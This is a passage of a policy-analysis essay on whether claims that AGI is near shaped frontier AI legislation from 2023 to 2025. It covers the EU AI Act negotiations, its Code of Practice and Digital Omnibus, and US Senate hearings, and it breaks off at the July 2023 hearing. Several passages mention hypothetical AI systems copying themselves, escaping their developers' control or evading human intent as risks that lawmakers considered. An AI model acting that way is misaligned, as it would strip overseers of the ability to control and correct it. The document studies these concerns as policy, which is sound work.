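# Whether Arguments That AGI Is Near Changed Laws on Frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

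## The argument, the outcomes, and how to tell whether one changed the other

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in Europe and the United States debated their first rules for the most capable AI systems. The European Union adopted obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models. The US Congress held many hearings but enacted no statute on such models. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in a weaker form.

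Over the same three years, scientists, campaigners and heads of AI companies told these legislators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might be only years away. It is hard to establish whether that claim changed any of the outcomes, because some of the people who warned about AI gave no date, and some of the legislators who repeated the warnings had other reasons to vote as they did.

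### AGI and frontier AI

People who forecast AGI define it in different ways. OpenAI has long used the term for a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". TIME reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also defined AGI financially, as a system that could earn the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a plainer definition in CSET's 2025 *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, describing AGI as AI that is as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human.

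Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, the company described this as AI that performs at Nobel Prize level in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does, and works through complex tasks for days or weeks. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so two people who both predict "2027" may disagree about what will happen that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very sloppy term".

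Frontier AI is easier to define. It means the most capable general-purpose models of the moment; Toner's examples were Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and two others. Any such list goes out of date within months, so lawmakers use measurable stand-ins such as the computing power used in training, the training cost, or the developer's revenue. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The computing threshold is about five times what was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to an estimate in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). A threshold like this involves no position on AGI, so a legislator who thinks AGI is fifty years off, or impossible, can still vote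 for it.

### Four arguments that often travel together

The imminent-AGI argument is that AGI or something comparable will probably arrive within a few years, so governments should act, or refrain from acting, now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it in a June 2025 *New York Times* article against the moratorium on state laws, then planned to last ten years. He wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*.

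The catastrophic-risk argument is that advanced AI could cause mass casualties, loss of human control or extinction. It does not depend on when advanced AI will arrive. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence version, whose signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

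People who make the unpredictability argument claim only that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in some years, so governments should stay free to act. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, posted on June 3, 2025 that there was "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years" and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous (Washington Examiner, 2025).

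The race argument is that a rival, usually China, will get to powerful AI first if regulation slows domestic companies. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made this argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), saying America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

These arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which conflict. A person who expects AGI in early 2027 claims to know a good deal about the future, while the unpredictability argument assumes that nobody does. Speakers combine them anyway. Amodei, for example, followed his two-year forecast with an appeal to unpredictability, saying that in ten years "all bets are off".

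Believing that AGI is near does not commit anyone to regulation either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee on China in June 2025 that powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) also argued that the United States could win the race to build it, but that winning would not be enough without safety. Clark asked for tighter export controls on chips, more federal capacity to test models, and faster use of AI by government agencies. A member who believed his date could reasonably have come to favor testing, while another could have decided that, with eighteen months left in the race, any rule that might slow American companies was a bad idea.

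For this reason, a legislator's remark is evidence about the imminent-AGI argument only if it includes a claim about timing. Much of the record consists of speeches about extinction that include no such claim, and these belong to the catastrophic-risk argument.

### What legislators heard about dates

The best-known public appeals of 2023 and 2024 did not forecast when AGI would arrive. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, that has drawn more than 31,000 signatures. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. Its urgency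 was about the present. It warned that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that the companies were in a race that nobody controlled.

The extinction statement followed on May 30, 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended it by comparison with COVID-19, saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics either and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions. This argument for precaution would hold even if AGI were decades away.

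On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control of autonomous systems and human extinction. It called on companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed. Within two weeks, the staff analysis of SB 1047 opened with three paragraphs of the letter.

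Predictions that gave a date for AGI became common in 2025. Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and told Bloomberg that it would probably come during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. According to TIME, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had both said that AI could outsmart humans by 2026. In March, Anthropic gave the White House an estimate of late 2026 or early 2027. Toner told a House Judiciary subcommittee that the heads of the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years, and added that even if they were too optimistic, AI of this kind would transform the economy and the international order. In December, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made a firmer claim, telling a Senate panel that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

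The most detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed the employees' letter, and four co-authors. It describes, a few months at a time, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Over the course of 2027, the company's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it plausible that this progress could be up to about five times slower or faster. They presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

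The title *AI 2027* suggested a firmer date than its authors held. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland recalls in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that his median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. Press reports added enough confusion that the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A legislator who knew the scenario only from headlines probably learned the 2027 date without the uncertainty around it.

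Legislators could also hear doubts that AGI was near. In the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, more than 2,700 participants collectively estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thought there was too much uncertainty for categorical declarations. Most of the people predicting that AGI would arrive soon ran companies that were raising money to build it, which gave skeptical legislators an easy reason to discount their predictions.

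AI has since advanced quickly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and his group estimated that progress had been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. But a forecast's accuracy does not show whether it persuaded anyone, because people often act on bad forecasts and ignore good ones, and a senator who voted in July 2025 could not have known what would happen in 2026.

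The order of events matters. Attributing an outcome in 2023 or 2024 to arguments that AGI was near requires evidence from somewhere other than the famous letters, perhaps from private briefings or hearings. In the fights of 2025, people were plainly predicting when AGI would arrive, but it is unclear whether those predictions made a difference.

### Four stages and five tests

An argument can affect a bill at four points: when someone decides to introduce it, when drafters and negotiators settle its text, when members vote, and when a governor or president signs or vetoes it. In the European Union, where no governor or president holds a veto, the agreement of the member states' governments plays a similar part. Only one sponsor has to be convinced to introduce a bill, but a majority has to be convinced to pass it, and then one person decides whether to veto it. So an argument could lead someone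 to introduce a bill without affecting whether it becomes law.

The pivotal actors matter most, meaning any legislator, governor or government whose change of mind would have changed the outcome. Greene was briefly one. The Washington Examiner noted that the House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by a single vote in May 2025. Greene voted for the bill but said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

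Five tests help to judge whether an argument moved such people. They are an informal checklist written for these fights, not an established method from political science.

1. Did the pivotal actors state the argument as their reason? Veto messages, signing statements, floor speeches and interviews are the places to look. A sponsor's enthusiasm is no help here unless the sponsor's own vote was in doubt.

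2. Did they move after hearing it? The ideal case is a member on record on one side who hears the argument and then turns up on the other. Members who agreed all along show nothing, however well they put it.

3. Did the text change to match? Fear of catastrophe fits clauses about mass casualties or about shutting a model down. A belief that AGI is close fits early deadlines, or a clause that names AGI. The match counts for little if the clause was in the bill before the argument came up.

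4. Does a rival explanation predict the same result? The main rivals are federalism, child safety, industry money and party alignment. If a member has spent twenty years opposing preemption, the practice of overriding state laws with a federal one, then a vote against the moratorium needs no theory about AGI.

5. What happened to similar bills without the argument? If AI bills that nobody defended with talk of AGI or catastrophe passed by similar margins and lost similar clauses on the way, the talk probably added little. This comparison is always rough, since no two bills face quite the same opponents.

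A documented change of mind is stronger evidence than all the other kinds combined, but it is rare. Usually the evidence is a stated reason, which can overstate or understate the argument's influence.

Public statements can exaggerate an argument's influence, because people often make them when no decision depends on what they say. At the June 2025 hearing where Clark testified, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". An observer quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* thought it the most AGI-serious discussion Congress had ever held, but no vote on a bill depended on it. Advocates on the winning side also have a motive to claim credit. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That may well be right, but it is the company's own account.

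Politicians' stated reasons can also hide an argument that persuaded them. Altman acknowledged in January 2025 that some people would find talk of superintelligence "crazy", and a politician facing an election has more reason than he does to avoid sounding that way. A member who privately expects AGI by 2028 may prefer to talk about children or states' rights, which are respectable reasons and also true. Greene's post gave two reasons, states' rights and AI's unpredictability, and either would have been enough. She also said, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that even AI's creators do not know whether it "will kill us all". Her votes on other questions of federal power might show which of these mattered most to her, since her words alone do not.

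### An invented vote

Suppose a chamber of 100 seats votes on a frontier AI bill that needs 51 votes. In the debate, 60 members say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Of these, 49 vote yes and 11 vote no, mostly because they think the bill would give China the lead in AI. Another 38 members never mention catastrophe and vote no. The remaining two withhold their support until the last day, then vote yes, and the bill passes 51 to 49. Both say they decided to support it because the sponsor exempted small companies, which include every start-up in their districts.

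Without the exemption, the bill would have failed 49 to 51, even though 60 members cited catastrophic risk in their speeches. A count of speeches would make that argument look decisive, because those 60 included 49 of the 51 members who voted yes. The other 11 voted no, which shows that members could accept the argument and still reject the bill.

The argument may still have affected the outcome, because the bill had no votes to spare. If even one of the 49 supported it only out of fear of catastrophe, the argument was necessary too. One way to check is to look at how the same 49 voted on another AI bill from the same sponsor, one that nobody defended on grounds of catastrophe. If 47 of them also backed that bill, party loyalty explains nearly all the support for the first, but if only 30 did, the argument probably secured a good share of the votes. Even then, the votes would show the effect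 of arguments about catastrophic risk, not about imminent AGI, because nobody in the chamber mentioned a date for AGI.

If the bill had passed by a wide margin, say 90 to 10, no single member's vote would have decided the result. The same five tests would then apply to the decision of someone who could still have stopped the bill a week earlier, such as a committee chair who dropped an objection.

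## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2025

The European Union settled its rules for general-purpose AI in a trilogue, the closed negotiation between three institutions in which EU laws usually reach their final form. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, each adopt their own version. Their negotiators then bargain over a single text, with the Commission in the room, and both the Parliament and the Council have to approve the result. The negotiators took no roll-call votes on the AI rules, and outsiders know about the bargaining only from leaks and from negotiators who chose to talk. This makes it harder than in an American legislature to establish who changed their mind and why.

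### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It separated unacceptable risks from high and limited ones, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Language models are harder to classify this way than software that ranks job applicants, because the same model can draft a poem, a contract or a computer virus, and its developer cannot know in advance how people will use it.

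Some governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. The Council's negotiating position, which ministers adopted in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release, already had provisions on general-purpose AI. But ChatGPT made a political issue of what had been a drafting problem. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament working on the Act wrote in an open letter that public access to powerful AI, and its fast improvement over the previous year, had made them "pause and reflect on our work", as The Next Web reported. They promised rules for "foundation models", meaning models that developers can adapt to many purposes (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). That June, the Parliament voted to put obligations on the companies that make these models.

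The letter also shows how the debate about AGI reached Brussels, since it was partly a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of a few weeks earlier, which had raised the prospect of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" people. According to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI systems*, the members of Parliament disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but shared what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI was evolving fast and needed political attention. They said progress was faster and more unpredictable than expected, and feared a widening gap between AI and people's ability to steer it. They were making the unpredictability argument, and gave no date for AGI. The pause letter probably helped to get foundation models onto the agenda, but members could also try ChatGPT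 for themselves, and that might well have been enough.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went further in her State of the Union address on September 13, 2023. She read the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement aloud to the Parliament and said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it (von der Leyen, 2023). She therefore wanted the Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and governments to set up a global panel of experts on AI like the one on climate change, and she announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

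The EU's most prominent official used the catastrophic-risk argument in the middle of the trilogue, but it probably did not change much there. Her Commission had proposed the Act two years before the extinction statement was published, the Parliament had already voted for obligations on foundation models, and she did not ask for any particular rule about those models. Two months later, the governments whose agreement mattered most tried to remove the obligations.

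### November 2023: three governments object

By the autumn, the Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, favored a tiered approach. As Jascha Bareis described it in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), developers of "high-impact" foundation models would have to test their models' safeguards by attacking them before release, and accept outside audits afterwards. Other developers would have lighter duties.

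The plan broke down at a technical meeting on November 10. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, French and German representatives asked for the plan to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's team ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, who advised the German member Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, he again saw a 50% chance that negotiators would finish it before the 2024 elections.

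Italy sided with France and Germany. The Act needed a qualified majority in the Council, and the three countries had nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block it.

On November 18, 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarized. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law. Companies would publish a technical sheet for each model, listing its intended uses and the results of bias tests. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches. The three countries argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI systems "rather than in the technology itself".

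The dispute is mainly about this last claim. If all the danger comes from applications, a regulator can wait until someone builds a hiring tool or a medical device and then inspect it. But if a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon, the danger exists before there is any product to inspect. A government that expected AGI within a few years would have had trouble defending the joint paper. The paper did not discuss such forecasts.

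### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two start-ups had been lobbying for much the same position. The fullest account of their lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it is not a neutral source, but it cites meeting records and documents that partner organizations obtained.

Mistral AI, a French company, was a few months old and had 22 employees. A little over two months after its founding, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. Mistral and another French AI start-up, Dust, were also invited to dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder later marveled that he could say something one week and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs.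 In 2022, while in office, he had said that more regulation was needed, but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

The German company Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that lawmakers should regulate only the application of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same position, which is also the central claim of the joint paper. The wording and timing match closely, but this does not prove that the claim came from Aleph Alpha, since large American companies had been making the same point.

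The start-ups used a version of the race argument in which Europe's main rival was the United States. They said strict rules would kill European AI before it could catch up. This argument did not require any view about how soon AGI would come, because a European company would have the same complaint whether it was behind in ordinary chatbots or in a race to superintelligence.

The strongest reply to them concerned cost. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, cited an estimate that compliance would add roughly 1 percent to the cost of developing quite advanced models. He thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay it.

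On November 17, the day before the three governments circulated their paper, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and for several days it was unclear who would run the company. This helped the paper's opponents. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", as Fortune (2023) reported. Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* described a renewed sense of urgency in the negotiations. On November 28, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

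### The deal of December 6 to 9

The last trilogue of 2023 began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, December 6. The negotiators talked for 22 hours before breaking to sleep, and by then they had agreed on rules for general-purpose AI. They met again on Friday morning to discuss policing and national security, and finished shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks in all.

Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding rules, but the codes became a way for companies to comply with binding rules. The Council got more of what it wanted on Friday. The Parliament had wanted to ban the police from using faces or other biometric features to identify people in public in real time, but it accepted exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks, finding victims and pursuing suspects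 in serious crimes.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded nearly the opposite, that the three governments had largely succeeded. Most of the binding obligations that the Parliament had proposed for every foundation model, such as checks on fundamental rights, were gone, leaving only transparency rules for most models. Both conclusions are defensible, because the Parliament kept binding duties in the law and the governments confined the demanding ones to a handful of models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later called the Act "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

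### What the Act requires

The Act creates two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training material, though open-source models are exempt from some of this. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. In a guide to the rules, the European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, so the category changes as the technology advances.

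Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model is presumed to belong to the higher tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. California's SB 1047 later set a threshold ten times higher. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and its staff are reviewing it.

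Above the line, developers have four duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
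- protect the model, and the hardware that it runs on, against intruders.

Under the December deal, a company that breached its obligations could be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

The passage closest to the concerns of people who worry about AGI is the European Commission's *Recital 110*. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and explain its purpose but impose no duties. *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bias, disinformation and threats to privacy are on the same list. The recital does not mention extinction or include a forecast of when any of this might happen.

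The recital's phrase about control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on November 1, 2023. The recital's line about self-replication is nearly the same as one in a code of conduct that the G7 countries had issued two days earlier. France, Germany and Italy had accepted both documents, and in their joint paper they had pointed to the G7 process as their model. Europe's negotiators could therefore use language about loss of control that the most reluctant governments had already approved, in a nonbinding part of the law. This is good evidence that the catastrophic-risk argument shaped the text, but weak evidence that it changed any negotiator's position.

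### Why the rules survived

The negotiators' own explanations hardly mention catastrophe, and none of those cited here gives a date for AGI. Benifei complained about "visionary leaders" because voluntary promises cannot be enforced. He also said that the Parliament wanted to put its "chip on the table" while the United States, Britain and the G7 were producing their own rules. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and the Parliament's other lead negotiator, argued that such models needed oversight because of their impact and versatility, according to France 24's *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for AI, who chaired for the Council, praised the deal as an answer to "a global challenge in a fast-evolving technological environment". Zenner discussed the odds of passage and the timetable.

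Benifei and Tudorache had wanted rules for foundation models since the spring, and their reasons explain why the Parliament held out, even if some of the four privately worried about losing control of AI. It is harder to explain why France, Germany and Italy gave way.

Very few companies make foundation models, and many thousands build products on them. Bareis wrote that if the law puts no duties on the makers, the costs of compliance and liability fall on the small companies and public agencies downstream. Hacker made the same point in economic terms, arguing that the duty should lie with whoever can fix a problem most cheaply. If a flaw costs €1 million to repair in the model, or €10,000 in each of 1,000 products that use it, repairing the products costs ten times as much. This argument should have appealed to governments that wanted to protect business, and it doesn't depend on AI improving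 further. It would be the leading candidate to explain the outcome if there were any sign that officials in Paris or Berlin had accepted it, but Bareis and Hacker were commenting from outside the talks.

The negotiators were under time pressure to reach a deal. Spain's presidency of the Council ended on December 31, 2023, and elections to the Parliament were due in June 2024. IAPP (2023) reported that failure would have delayed the law by at least another year, with Hungary chairing the Council and a new Parliament whose makeup might be very different. Tudorache called December 6 "the last date". The deadline does not explain the deal's terms, however, because it could also have been met if the Parliament had dropped the rules for models or the three governments had accepted all of them.

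The Parliament could also offer concessions on other issues. Tudorache said in November that three disputes, over foundation models, police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement powers, were "interlinked" and had to be solved in parallel. The outcome looks like a trade in which the Parliament got more of what it wanted on models and the Council got more on policing. But no published document confirms a trade, and negotiators may have settled each dispute separately.

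The negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In December 2023, Hacker knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models trained with more than that. He wanted a threshold of 10²⁴ because he thought smaller models already posed risks such as malicious software and biological or chemical terrorism. If fear of catastrophe had been driving the negotiation, his number would have had a good chance of being adopted. For the time being, the higher threshold placed the demanding duties on American companies and required only paperwork from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which removed most of what France and Germany had objected to.

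Most likely, ChatGPT put general-purpose models on the agenda, the Parliament refused to drop them from the law, the deadline meant that failing to agree would hurt everyone, and a high threshold meant that the governments that had resisted gave up little. The catastrophic-risk argument probably influenced which duties the top tier contains, since adversarial testing and the assessment of large-scale harm make most sense to someone who takes such harm seriously. There is no sign that the argument that AGI is near had any effect. The talks were closed, so evidence that a private briefing swayed a minister could still emerge.

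### The Code of Practice and the campaign for a pause

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Article 55 does not specify which risks companies should test for or how. A Code of Practice, published that July, provides this detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can rely on it to show that they comply, and those that do not sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

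The safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This turned one phrase in a nonbinding recital into a regular task for the companies that signed. By the summer of 2025 the heads of several of these companies were publicly predicting AGI within a few years. Those predictions are an unlikely source of the requirement, because the Code's drafters were elaborating an existing law whose recital already included the risk, and negotiators had settled that recital before most of the forecasts appeared.

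While they worked, a campaign was under way to stop the clock. In early July the chief executives of large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, urged the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Denmark's digital minister asked for something similar. A Commission spokesperson answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

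That answer did not change for general-purpose models. The duties started on schedule a month later, although the Commission could not fine the companies until August 2026. For the rest of the Act, the answer changed in November.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI part postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices. Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Member governments approved it on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, less than a week before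 the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
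| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The rules that came closest to addressing AGI stayed on schedule, while the rules about everyday uses of AI slipped by a year or more. The stated reasons for the delay were practical, though someone who thought AGI was near might have chosen the same schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The European standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Developers of general-purpose models did not depend on those standards, because they had the Code of Practice. Their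 duties were also already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and suspending a law that companies have started to follow is harder than postponing a deadline.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office somewhat by making it the sole supervisor of AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only gained time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

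### Human reasoning "already next year"

On February 11, 2025, between the Act's adoption and the Omnibus, von der Leyen told an AI summit in Paris that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Her 2023 speech had not included such a claim about timing. She said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was about action. The action was mainly investment, and the same day she announced a plan to mobilize $206 billion for AI in Europe and said that the AI race was "far from over", as Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) reported. Hacker had complained in 2023 that the AI Act deal came without any such money.

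In May 2025, von der Leyen made the forecast herself at a conference in Brussels. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this in 2026 (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Approaching human reasoning is a lower bar than AGI, but the remark counts as an imminent-AGI argument because she offered the date as a reason to act.

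She was calling for a change to the budget. The EU commits 90 percent of its seven-year budget in advance and keeps less than 4 percent flexible, and she wanted more room to respond to surprises, including AI, storms, floods and heatwaves. She followed the forecast with the unpredictability argument, saying that it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She did not connect the forecast to the AI Act, whose duties for the most capable models were to begin in less than three months.

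In an open letter, reposted under the title *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, some scientists asked her to retract the remark, check companies' marketing claims and seek impartial evidence. They also pointed to harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Six months after the budget speech, her Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which lawmakers had written to address such harms.

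## The US Congress in 2023 and 2024: many hearings and no frontier AI statute

US senators heard forecasts about advanced AI that gave dates in July 2023, a year and a half before von der Leyen first mentioned such a forecast in Paris. One senator repeated them in stronger form, and several proposed requiring companies to get a license for their most advanced models. No licensing bill got a committee vote before that Congress ended in January 2025.

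A bill usually has to get through a committee in each chamber and then get time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats held the Senate in these two years and Republicans held the House. The fate of an AI bill therefore depended mainly on committee chairs and party leaders, most of whom were not talking about superhuman AI.

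### May 2023: Altman asks for a license

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, records his proposal for an agency that would grant and revoke licenses for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities." He also wanted models to have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, with independent experts checking the results.

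He tied the license to AGI without saying when AGI would arrive. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what kind of scheme could cover such a broad technology, he answered that existing models did not require one. He wanted it because AGI was approaching, though he said this "may take a long time". Near the end of the hearing, he said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, thought AGI was not close and suggested 50 years as a round figure. But he too wanted a new agency and safety reviews before release, so a senator could support them without deciding when AGI would arrive.

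The senators were mostly interested in more immediate problems. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Hawley listed job losses, invasions of privacy, manipulation and harm to elections. He doubted that an agency would help, because companies tend to capture their regulators, and preferred to let injured people sue. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put elections and company liability in its headline.

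### July 2023: "perhaps just a couple of years away"

The subcommittee met again on July 25. In *The Future is Here* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year. The second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that this time the witnesses talked about dates.

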